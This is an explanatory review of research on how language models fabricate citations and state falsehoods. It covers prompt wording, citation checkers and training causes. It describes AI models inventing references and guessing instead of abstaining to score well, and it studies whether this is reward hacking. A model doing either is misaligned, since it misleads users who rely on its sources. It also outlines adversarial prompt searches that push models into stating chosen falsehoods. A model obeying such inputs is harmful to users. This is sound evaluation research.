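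The team tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, and compared their replies to the same claims with and without a citation. A judge model with the correct answers marked whether each reply was a hallucination. The error rate includes replies that wrongly deny a true claim, so it is broader than a fabrication rate.

Citations raised every model's average error rate across true and false claims. The largest increases came from fabricated citations on true claims. Claude's error rate on true claims rose from 32.1% without a citation to 47.1% with a fabricated one, an increase of 15.0 percentage points. The increase was 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2, the least affected model.

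On false claims, fabricated citations had the opposite effect on some models. Claude's error rate fell by 6.5 points and Llama's by 13.9.

The average can still rise because the increase on true claims was larger than the fall on false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, and with each change measured against the same kind of claim without a citation, the average increase is about 4 points for both Claude, (15.0 − 6.5) / 2, and Llama, (22.3 − 13.9) / 2. Llama's result is approximate because its two figures come from samples of different sizes.

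A single change in behaviour could produce both effects. If a citation makes a model more likely to reject the claim next to it, whether or not the claim is true, the model will correctly reject more false claims but also wrongly reject more true ones. The methods for catching false premises had the same side effect.

Khurana and colleagues likewise suggest that citations trigger closer scrutiny in Claude, Llama and GPT 5.4 mini. This doesn't explain the results for the two Gemma models or Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, which made more errors on both kinds of claim. In those models, a citation may have made false claims more believable, though error rates on false claims rose by at most 4.6 points.

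Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. The prestige of the journal named in an invented citation made no consistent difference. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while giving only a name and a year was the least harmful for six.

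The worst results were for general knowledge, where Claude and Llama both erred on about 77% of true claims that were paired with a fabricated citation. Some of these errors may have been reasonable doubts about the source. Half of the benchmark's citations came from a different field than the claim, so a simple historical fact might be attributed to a medical journal. A cautious model could object to the mismatch, and a judge with only two labels might mark that objection as a denial of the fact.

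The general-knowledge claims also had no real citations of their own, so the team borrowed some from the other fields. This makes the comparison between real and fabricated citations weak for these claims.

### Searching for a prompt that fails

The method that takes the most effort uses software to find a prompt that triggers an error. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) first chose a false statement, for example that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. A program then changed the prompt piece by piece, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to produce that statement.

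The program started from either random text or an ordinary question, and it could change only a limited part of the question. Its success rates on two small open models were as follows.

| Starting point | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | 92% | 54% |
| Random text | 81% | 31% |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of only 26 questions, so they are rough. Still, a string that means nothing to a human reader could make a model state a particular falsehood in a fluent sentence.

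Yao and colleagues say the altered questions keep their original meaning, but they limited only how many pieces the program could replace. Many of the altered questions are garbled, and some contain part of the wrong answer. The one about who founded Apple included the name "Barry", and the model answered "Barry Diller". Such a reply may reflect the added name more than a mistake about the original question.

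The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for their commercial chatbots. An ordinary user couldn't run it and would never type the prompts it finds.

*The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need inside access. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite questions from TruthfulQA to make them harder to read, less formal and more abstract, then put them to other models. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that often lead people to repeat common misconceptions. GPT-4o also scored the answers from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more factual error.

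The average score rose from 3.89 to 6.09 for LLaMA-2 and from 2.45 to 4.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Gemini was given Google search results, its score still rose from 2.00 to 3.40. These scores measure how serious the errors were, not the share of answers that were wrong.

The rewritten questions also did not fully keep their meaning. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.66, on a scale where an identical question scores 1 and a random one scored 0.07. Some of the extra errors may therefore have come from answering a slightly different or less clear question.

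In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition by having one model reword questions and another reject any version that added information, left something out or changed the correct answer. They used 347 multiple-choice questions for which every tested model had originally favoured the correct option. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 tries produced a wrong choice with a false or unfaithful explanation.

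For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, rewording raised the success rate from 10% to 37%. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 64% to 81%. Most of Llama's failures therefore appeared without any rewording, because it had 30 chances to fail. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano rose by at least 20 points in most subjects, usually from below 10%.

In a sample of rewordings that the automatic check had accepted as keeping the question's meaning, one human annotator agreed with only 77% and another with only 68%. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have changed the question.

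Liang and colleagues also tried a method that produces nonsense strings, similar to the one in *LLM Lies*. It did worse than the unaltered questions, succeeding 10% of the time on Llama 3 8B compared with 64%. The 2023 result did not carry over to this task, even on small open models. Neither study tested nonsense strings on a commercial chatbot.

A successful search proves that a triggering prompt exists, but not how often users will type one, because the program discards the harmless wordings it tries. Suppose that 2% of the natural ways to word a question lead to a wrong answer, and that each wording fails independently. A search through 100 wordings would find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A user who picked a wording at random would get a wrong answer only 2% of the time.

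Such prompts still matter in some settings. Someone who wants a company's chatbot to produce a false statement needs only one prompt that works. A product with millions of users will also receive many unusual wordings by chance, though a garbled string is very unlikely to be among them.

Rewording has also worked on somewhat newer models. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave five open and five commercial models the relevant documents. Only the question's wording changed, so a failure could not be due to a poor search for documents. Rewording made the models' answers less faithful to the documents, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. Sharma and colleagues present this as a worst case because their software searched for the most damaging wording.

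## How the wording of a request for references changes how many are fake

Most people who receive fake citations from a chatbot have asked it for sources without arguing with it or looking for a prompt that makes it fail. Details in an ordinary request, such as the years it covers or the kind of overview it asks for, can make the share of fake citations several times higher or lower.

Measuring how wording affects the number of fake references takes thousands of citations, too many for a few researchers to look up by hand, so most studies use a program to check which ones exist. The program's rules can change how many are counted as fake as much as the wording of the request does.

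### How a program checks a citation

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a checker that starts by splitting each citation into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI. If there is a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a register where publishers record their DOIs. It also searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, and takes up to five candidates from each. Every candidate then gets a score:

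s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t measures how similar the two titles are, a how much the authors' surnames overlap, and v how similar the venues are, each from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a year off by one, and 0 otherwise. If the best candidate scores 0.85 or more, the program labels the citation "existing". It labels the citation "fabricated" if the best score is below 0.60 or there is no candidate, and "unresolved" if the best score is in between.

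If a chatbot cites a real article with the right title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors, the citation scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 and is unresolved. A citation with the right title and authors but a completely different journal and a year off by three also scores 0.80, although a reader could easily find that article.

Invented articles can end up in the same category. A chatbot might credit a made-up title to a real research team, with a journal and year in which the team did publish. If the search finds the team's real article, everything except the title gets full marks, for a score of 0.40. A title similarity of only one third then brings the total to 0.60, and two titles on the same subject can easily be that similar.

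Zhao and colleagues checked 100 citations by hand, and their results matched the program's on 75. Of the 32 citations the program had labelled existing, 31 did exist, and of the 33 it had labelled fabricated, 29 were. Of the 35 it had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 existed, and 15 remained unclear even after a manual search. The "existing" label is therefore the most reliable of the three, and the "fabricated" label misses many fakes.

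Other studies would classify the article with the wrong authors differently. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, searched by hand and counted a work as real only if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched, so they would call it fabricated. *GhostCite* compares only titles and would call it valid. The checker in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by the engineer M. Z. Naser, would also accept it. That checker gives 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, so the article would get 80, the minimum for a confirmed match. These differences make percentages from different studies hard to compare, but comparing two wordings within one study is safer because the same method checks the references from both.

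### Five versions of a request

Zhao and colleagues wrote 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports...", divided evenly among six subject groups from computing to the humanities. Four models answered each question with a short academic text and a reference list, at temperature zero and without access to outside sources. The answers contained 17,443 citations in total.

The basic request asked for one paragraph with exactly five citations. Other versions changed it as follows:

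- The year limit allowed only works published within a given range of years.
- The survey request asked for an overview of related work, sorted into three or four approaches, with eight citations.
- The non-disclosure request told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, in imitation of the policies of some commercial writing assistants.
- The combined request included all three changes.

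The table gives the percentage of citations that the checker labelled existing.

| Model | Basic | Year limit | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Even the basic request got no more than two verified references out of five from Claude on at least half of the questions. For the two small open models, the typical reply to most versions of the request had no verified references.

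Some of the remaining citations may be real, because between 36% and 61% of citations were unresolved. If the unresolved citations in each group split the way they did in the audit, the year limit raised the share of fake citations from about 37% to 59% for Claude and from about 50% to 69% for GPT-4o. These estimates could be off by a good deal, because the split comes from only 35 citations, pooled across models and requests.

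### Why a year limit does so much harm

Only 0.1% to 2.6% of the models' citations fell outside the years the prompt allowed. A user who asked for work from 2021 to 2025 would get references dated within that range, but most of them could not be found.

A model can easily meet a limit on publication years by writing a permitted year, whether or not the rest of the reference is real. To name a real paper, it must have learned one that fits the topic and was published in those years. If it can't recall one, it can still make up a plausible title and attach a permitted year.

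The date limits in this experiment were also hard to meet. All 144 ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so it can't have learned a paper from 2025. Papers from the few years before 2025 had little time to gather citations, and Niimi's results suggest that models reproduce little-cited papers badly.

*GhostCite* found a similar pattern without setting any limit. It had 13 models supply references in 40 fields of computer science and sorted the results by the year each reference gave. Among references dated 2000, 27.61% were invalid, and the share rose steadily to 98.75% for those dated 2025. But the models also make up the dates on invented references, so some of the rise may come from their putting recent dates on made-up papers rather than from difficulty with recent papers.

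Zhao and colleagues avoid that problem because they set the years themselves, but they can't separate the effect of having a limit from the effect of asking for recent work. They didn't test an older range such as 1995 to 2000, which might add far fewer fake references.

Recent papers are also more likely to be missing from the databases, as preprints and workshop papers often are. The checker may therefore have failed to confirm some real papers. This could explain part of the drop, but hardly a fall as large as GPT-4o's, from 23.5% to 1.9%.

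### Surveys, long lists and examples

The survey request helped Claude, whose share of verified citations rose by 9.4 percentage points (margin of error about 3 to 16). It hurt both open models and made no significant difference to GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude has enough real references to draw on. That explanation fits the request, since an overview of a field calls for its best-known works, which a large model is likely to have learned. A small model that knows few of these works is asked for eight references instead of five. Qwen's share of citations labelled fabricated rose to 54.7%, the highest in the study.

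Despite Claude's improvement, its surveys contained more citations labelled fabricated than its replies to the basic request, with an average of 1.3 per reply compared with 0.8. The share of citations labelled fabricated was about the same, at 16% for the survey, but the survey's list was longer. The average number of verified citations doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8.

The survey request changed both the form of the text and the number of citations, so either could have caused the results. The number alone seems to matter little. *GhostCite* asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent effect on the share that was invalid.

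The example papers in the study's prompts had an unintended effect. In the field of artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 Fast was invalid, and the researchers found that the model had stitched most of them together from the examples. A user who pastes in a few known papers and asks for more like them could also get fake references, though this happened with one model in one field.

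The non-disclosure request had a small effect, and some of it may come from how the citations were checked. Zhao and colleagues report that models left out DOIs more often when told not to claim access to training documents. The DOI is the checker's strongest evidence, so leaving it out moved more citations from "existing" to "unresolved" without making them any less real.

When all three changes applied at once, the year limit outweighed the other two. Claude's advantage on surveys disappeared, and only one in 200 of GPT-4o's citations could be verified. The models cited no fewer references, still supplying between 7.4 and 8 per reply.

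### Recent papers and classic papers

Naser compared requests for recent work with requests for classics, using ten models without web search and 101 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. One prompt asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025 and the key papers behind them. The other, which Naser calls the "seminal" request, asked for the most important and influential papers on the topic and gave no dates. Both prompts told the model to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers it was confident existed.

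Naser counted 74.1% of the citations as hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The experiment on year limits found a difference in the same direction but tested far fewer models. However, Naser's two prompts differ in more than their dates, since one asks about advances and the other just asks for papers.

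Both figures are higher than the 41.7% rate across all 69,557 citations in the study, so the total must include other citations that were mostly real.

A likely source is a separate task, described in the paper's appendix, in which the models received a list of real papers and had to pick the five most relevant. Naser doesn't say how many citations came from this task, but the other numbers allow an estimate. The study collected 15,150 replies, or 1,515 per model. With 101 topics and three repeats, each version of a prompt produced 303 replies per model. The requests for recent and for seminal papers account for 606 of the 1,515, and a test without citations for another 303, which leaves 606 for picking from lists.

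With eight papers per request and five per list, about 62% of the citations would come from memory and 38% from the lists. If 64.6% of the citations from memory were hallucinated (the average of 74.1% and 55.0%) and none of those from the lists were, the overall rate would be about 40%, close to the reported 41.7%. So the rates for recent and seminal work most likely describe only the citations from memory.

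The paper's significance test for the two requests doesn't fit this reading. It has a chi-squared value of 917.6 and an effect size of 0.115. In a test of this kind, the number of cases is the first figure divided by the square of the second, or roughly 69,400, so the test seems to have covered nearly all the citations, including those from the lists. The direction of the difference is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

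### What Naser's model ranking measures

Naser reports hallucination rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the totals include papers picked from lists, a user who simply asks for references should expect higher rates.

They may also favor some models more than others. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 citations, while eight of the other models gave between about 6,800 and 9,000. If it had picked five papers from every list, 3,030 of its citations would have come from the lists and only about 525 from memory, and its 406 hallucinated citations would be most of those 525. The real split must have been somewhat different, because GPT-5-nano gave 3,293 citations, and the same calculation would leave only 263 from memory, fewer than the 767 it hallucinated. Still, GPT-5-mini may rank first largely because it rarely cited from memory. In *GhostCite*, where the models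 had no lists to pick from, the full-size GPT-5 produced invalid references 50.92% of the time.

The study's scoring threshold also pushes the rates up. Naser's checker counts a citation as hallucinated if it scores below 80 out of 100, but 58.3% of the citations below that cutoff scored between 65 and 79. When GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for a sample of 75 citations in that range, it classified 71 as real. Most citations in that range were evidently to real papers but had errors in the details, so they were not fake.

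If everything from 65 up counts as real, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates for individual models range from 9.3% to 23.8%. The differences between older and newer models also shrink.

| Model | Hallucinated, match needs 80 points | Hallucinated, match needs 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
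| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

OpenAI's improvement drops from 34 percentage points to about 7. Anthropic's newer model still does worse than its older one, but by less than 4 points. Naser doesn't report results at the lower threshold for recent and seminal requests, so the 74.1% and 55.0% figures also include many real papers with wrong details.

The rate also varied by subject. At the stricter threshold, it was 26.6% for language AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose journals mostly require a subscription and so appear less often in training text.

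### When the request doesn't mention citations

Naser also collected 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for citations. The program found no citations in them, and Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced".

However, the prompts in this test explicitly forbade citations instead of just not asking for them. Both the model's general instructions and the user's message included a ban on citing specific papers, authors or references. The program that checked these replies was also stricter than the one used for the others. It required at least two signs of a formal reference, such as an author with a year and the name of a journal, so a passing mention of "Smith's 2019 study" would not have counted.

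The result therefore shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite, which is useful for anyone who wants an explanation without references. A test of whether models cite unasked has to use prompts that neither request nor forbid citations.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It gave eight open models 90 research-level mathematics problems each, without internet access. Solving a problem doesn't require a bibliography, but 87.4% of the 720 solution attempts referred to at least one source, and 54.0% contained at least one that an AI agent could not find on the web. The agent judged 17.6% of the 19,864 references to be fake. Some of those may be real but obscure, since the agent could only search what is online.

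Newer models referred to sources far more often. DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.9 mentions of sources per attempt, of which 0.5 were fake. Its successor, DeepSeek V4-Pro, averaged 57.8, of which 11.6 were fake. These counts include the models' working as well as their final answers, so a user might never see many of the references.

Words such as "paper" or "journal" appeared in 66.9% of the attempts at research problems but in 10.0% of those at problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Academic questions seem to prompt academic writing habits, including citation, even without a request for citations.

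The researchers also tried a different prompt on one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, telling it to work on the problem as stated and point out any steps it could not resolve. Over 500 problems, the share of replies with fake citations fell from 38% to 7%. Without this prompt, the model declined to attempt the problem in 22% of replies, and many of those replies surveyed known results instead. With the prompt, the model attempted every problem. A model working on a proof has less occasion to list literature, which may explain much of the drop.

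Chatbots fabricate citations more often when asked for sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave the same post-trained open models the same questions under two prompts. Fabricated citations appeared in 34.18% of answers under a neutral prompt and in 73.70% when the prompt asked for sources.

### From GPT-3.5 to the newest models

The usual baseline for this work is from April 2023, when Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 subjects typical of first-year college essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They told each model to act as an academic researcher and to write about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources.

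GPT-3.5 gave 222 citations, of which 55% were fake, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper, so the number of fakes per paper fell less sharply than the percentage, from about 2.9 to 1.8.

The share of fake references varied widely by type of source. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. For GPT-4, these shares were 18% and 8%. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters, often along with the books that were meant to contain them, though there were only 33 chapters in all.

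Only one of the 84 papers, written by GPT-3.5, included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources.

Linardon and colleagues used nearly the same request in 2025, and GPT-4o made up 19.9% of its references, which was no better than GPT-4's rate two years earlier. The study's more specialised topics may have cancelled out an improvement in the model.

*GhostCite* tested 13 models, most of them released in 2025, by asking only for a fixed number of references in a given field. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.84%. The field mattered almost as much as the model. Averaged over all the models, 28.80% of references were invalid in computational linguistics and 80.19% in digital libraries.

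Topaz and colleagues tested the newest models with closed-book results, in April and July 2026. The model had to supply the reference missing from each of 69 passages, but in 50 of them the original reference was a published fake. In those cases the model could not recover the original and had to either find a real paper that suited the passage or decline.

This helps explain why the 35.3% rate for models released in 2026 is about twice GPT-4's rate in 2023. Even on this task, Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, the highest share of the 26 models, while Ministral 3B never did.

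The request also affects the results when a chatbot can search the web. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked for orthopaedic treatment recommendations with a list of supporting references, and 7.13% of the 2,736 references they received were fabricated.

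## How much comes from the prompt and how much from training

Asking for sources can sharply increase how many fake citations a chatbot produces. One explanation, reflected in Naser's phrase "prompt-induced", is that the request causes the fabrication, because the model would not have invented a source if nobody had asked for one. Another explanation is that training teaches a model to supply whatever a good answer seems to need, whether or not it has the facts, and the request only triggers that behavior. Users could avoid most fake citations by asking differently if the first explanation is right, but the remedy is mostly up to the companies that train the models if the second is.

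Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) make a similar distinction in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*. They call a fabrication "prompting-induced" when a vague or misleading prompt leads to it, and "model-intrinsic" when it appears even though the prompt is well organised. A plain request for two sources is hard to classify this way, because it is clear and reasonable but can double the share of replies that contain a fake citation.

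### Why a model learns to guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces fabrication to both stages of training. In the first stage, the base model learns to write text that resembles its training text, but some facts follow no pattern. For example, a person's name doesn't predict their birthday.

Their proof compares writing statements with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task in a crude way, by accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a high enough probability. Leaving out two corrections that are usually small, the result is:

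rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging

A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from a wrong one gives all the dates similar probabilities, so it will usually write one of the 364 wrong dates. For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

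References fit this argument less well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a published work usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other papers' bibliographies, so few references should be one-off facts. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Niimi's results fit that suggestion, since a few mentions were evidently not enough for GPT-4.1 to recall a paper. The prompt told the model to leave a field blank if unsure, but the model still invented some papers outright. Gaps in what the model has learned are therefore part of the explanation, but they don't explain why it makes up an answer instead of leaving the field blank.

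Post-training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that fabrications are inevitable. They argue that the usual scoring discourages abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model gets a higher score on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining.

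A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that "I don't know" still earns 0 but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test demands. A model that has probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The score is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. At 60% confidence, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. (In the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

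The 2025 version also reviews ten popular tests, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong. Such grading can hide large differences between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

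In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they conflicted. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%. But its average score, with 1 point subtracted for each wrong answer, rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means the share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A company that chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject this safeguard, even though it removed two-thirds of the errors.

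Stating the scoring rule in the question also made the models more cautious. Without the safeguard, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, though, the models were still not cautious enough. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Guessing is provably the best strategy on these tests. Whether the tests have made models guess depends on how companies use the scores, which Kalai and colleagues did not measure. GPT-5-mini fits the theory poorly, since OpenAI released it even though it often abstains, which lowers its accuracy.

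*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the ratings that guide post-training. Raters who compare replies often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a reward based on their choices can favour a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training but does worse at what its designers want. With citations, the designers want real sources, but a rater who doesn't look them up can only reward an answer for appearing to have them.

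### The same questions at every stage of training

In November 2026 Naboulsi published an experiment on whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because some developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Companies don't offer the base versions of their commercial chatbots.

The twelve copies were four versions each of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four versions were the base model, one trained on example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release.

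The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct citation at all because the work in question did not exist. Each model answered every question with four different prompts:

- The bare prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt added a request for at least two academic citations.
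- The abstention prompt added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.
- The length prompt asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

This produced 43,200 replies. Naboulsi counted a reply as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, so a reply without citations counted as clean even if it contained an invented fact.

The replies contained 40,840 citations, which were hard to check. In a pilot sample of 50, a program that searched databases matched Naboulsi's own labels only 46% of the time. Adding a second check by a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so labeling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 from the main experiment, the two-step check was about 72% accurate, and 78% of the citations it labeled fake were fake.

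Even among citations that the databases had confirmed, 8 of 20 turned out to be fake. Naboulsi therefore had the second judge re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations, which raised the measured rates of fabrication. The judge also became more likely to call a citation fake partway through its work, and Naboulsi could not establish why. This shift did not differ by training stage, but tests of whether it differed by prompt gave mixed results. Comparisons between groups are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

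### What asking for citations did

The table shows the estimated percentage of replies with at least one fake citation.

| Models | Bare question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Post-trained | 34.2 | 73.7 |

These estimates give each kind of question equal weight. The raw figures for post-trained models are 39.5% and 68.9%. Re-examining the confirmed citations affects the result more than the weighting does. Without the re-examination, the estimate for post-trained models rises from 31.7% to 57.2%, an increase of 25.5 percentage points instead of 39.5 points.

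The fall among base models doesn't mean they are more honest, because they rarely cite anything and mostly stop citing when asked for citations. They may repeat the prompt instead.

Naboulsi later added three more versions, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. When asked for citations, this model behaved more like a post-trained one, and its share of replies with a fake citation rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but the model's first-stage training may have included many examples of questions with answers. Adding Qwen reduced the average fall among base models from 8.3 points to 1.8, while the rise among post-trained models stayed at about 40.

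A request for citations may also lead to a longer reply, which has more room for references. The length prompt, which tests this, produced fake citations in 45.5% of the post-trained models' replies, compared with 73.8% for the citation prompt and 34.3% for the bare question. (These estimates weight the questions slightly differently from those in the table.) Length therefore explains some of the rise, but the citation prompt's rate was still 28 points higher than the length prompt's, or 13 points higher without the re-examination. But in an earlier pilot on Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, asking for length increased fabrication more than asking for citations did.

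The number of citations explains more of the rise. The citation prompt asked for at least two, and a reply counted if even one was fake. If each citation had a 40% chance of being fake, independently of the others, a reply with one citation would count 40% of the time and a reply with two would count 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, even though the model would be no more likely to invent a given reference. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the difference between how base and post-trained models reacted to the request became much smaller but did not disappear.

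The effect of each prompt also depended on the question. The next table gives the raw percentage of replies with a fake citation for all twelve versions together.

| Question about | Bare | Citation prompt | Length prompt | Abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2 | 44.9 | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| An obscure work | 29.4 | 50.9 | 30.3 | 8.2 |
| A work that doesn't exist | 55.0 | 60.8 | 68.1 | 13.9 |

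Asking for citations did the most harm on questions about well-known works. A model may have recalled the one work the question was about and then made up a second to reach the required number. For works that don't exist, the length prompt led to more fakes than the citation prompt, but that comparison is a little misleading because the figures include base models, which hardly cite at all when asked.

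Telling models they could be uncertain reduced fabrication for every kind of question, largely because they cited less. The share of replies with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Leaving out a citation is right when the work doesn't exist, but the reader may lose a real reference when the work is well known.

### What changed during post-training

On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of replies with a fake citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The next table covers all questions and prompts. Its last column, calculated from Naboulsi's figures, shows how many of the replies with citations had at least one fake.

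| Model and stage | Replies with any citation | Replies with a fake citation | Share of citing replies with a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, after example answers | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after example answers | 61.5% | 35.6% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 65% |
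| Tülu 3 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after example answers | 66.6% | 28.5% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

Post-training made OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3 cite far more often, but their replies with citations were about as likely to include a fake as before. Only the smaller Tülu 3 became clearly more likely to include a fake when it cited, and those replies also contained more citations each than before. The comparison is rough because the base models may have cited in response to different questions and prompts. Still, it suggests that post-training mainly taught these models to provide references and did little to teach them which ones to leave out.

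Most of the increase came when the models learned from example answers. Preference training added less, and the final stage added almost nothing. This weakens the reward-hacking hypothesis, because a model that learns from examples imitates them and receives no reward. The examples might have come from other models that had been through reward training, but that effect would be much less direct.

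Before running any of the models, Naboulsi also predicted that if post-training rewards the appearance of scholarship, fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. Instead, the odds of a fake citation rose at each stage by about the same factor for obscure works as for well-known ones (a ratio of 1.09, with a margin of error from 0.98 to 1.21).

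The original plan called for 23 versions. With only twelve, the test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the ratio was 0.93. The prediction failed both times, and the second estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

Another experiment tested whether a careless judge would favour the replies with more fake citations. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four visible features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. The model had no information about whether the cited works existed. When it compared replies from the final and base versions of OLMo 2, it preferred the final version's in 85.8% of pairs.

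Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference almost vanished, at 51.6%. The model was therefore favouring a higher number of citations, and their scholarly look made almost no difference. It was trained on replies from Tülu models, half of them post-trained, and not on the ratings used to train any real chatbot. A judge that counts references would favour post-trained models, but this evidence does not establish that such a judge influenced their training.

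### Rewards or obedience

Plain instruction-following could explain the same results. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't look anything up, it may invent them to comply, even if training never rewarded fake citations. The length prompt can't rule this out, because an instruction-following model will also respond differently to a request for paragraphs than to a request for sources.

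The effect of the abstention prompt fits this explanation well. The same models that supplied citations on request cited much less when the prompt said uncertainty was acceptable. If the models had a fixed tendency to produce references, the prompt should have had less effect. The large increase after training on example answers also fits, since those examples teach a model to carry out requests.

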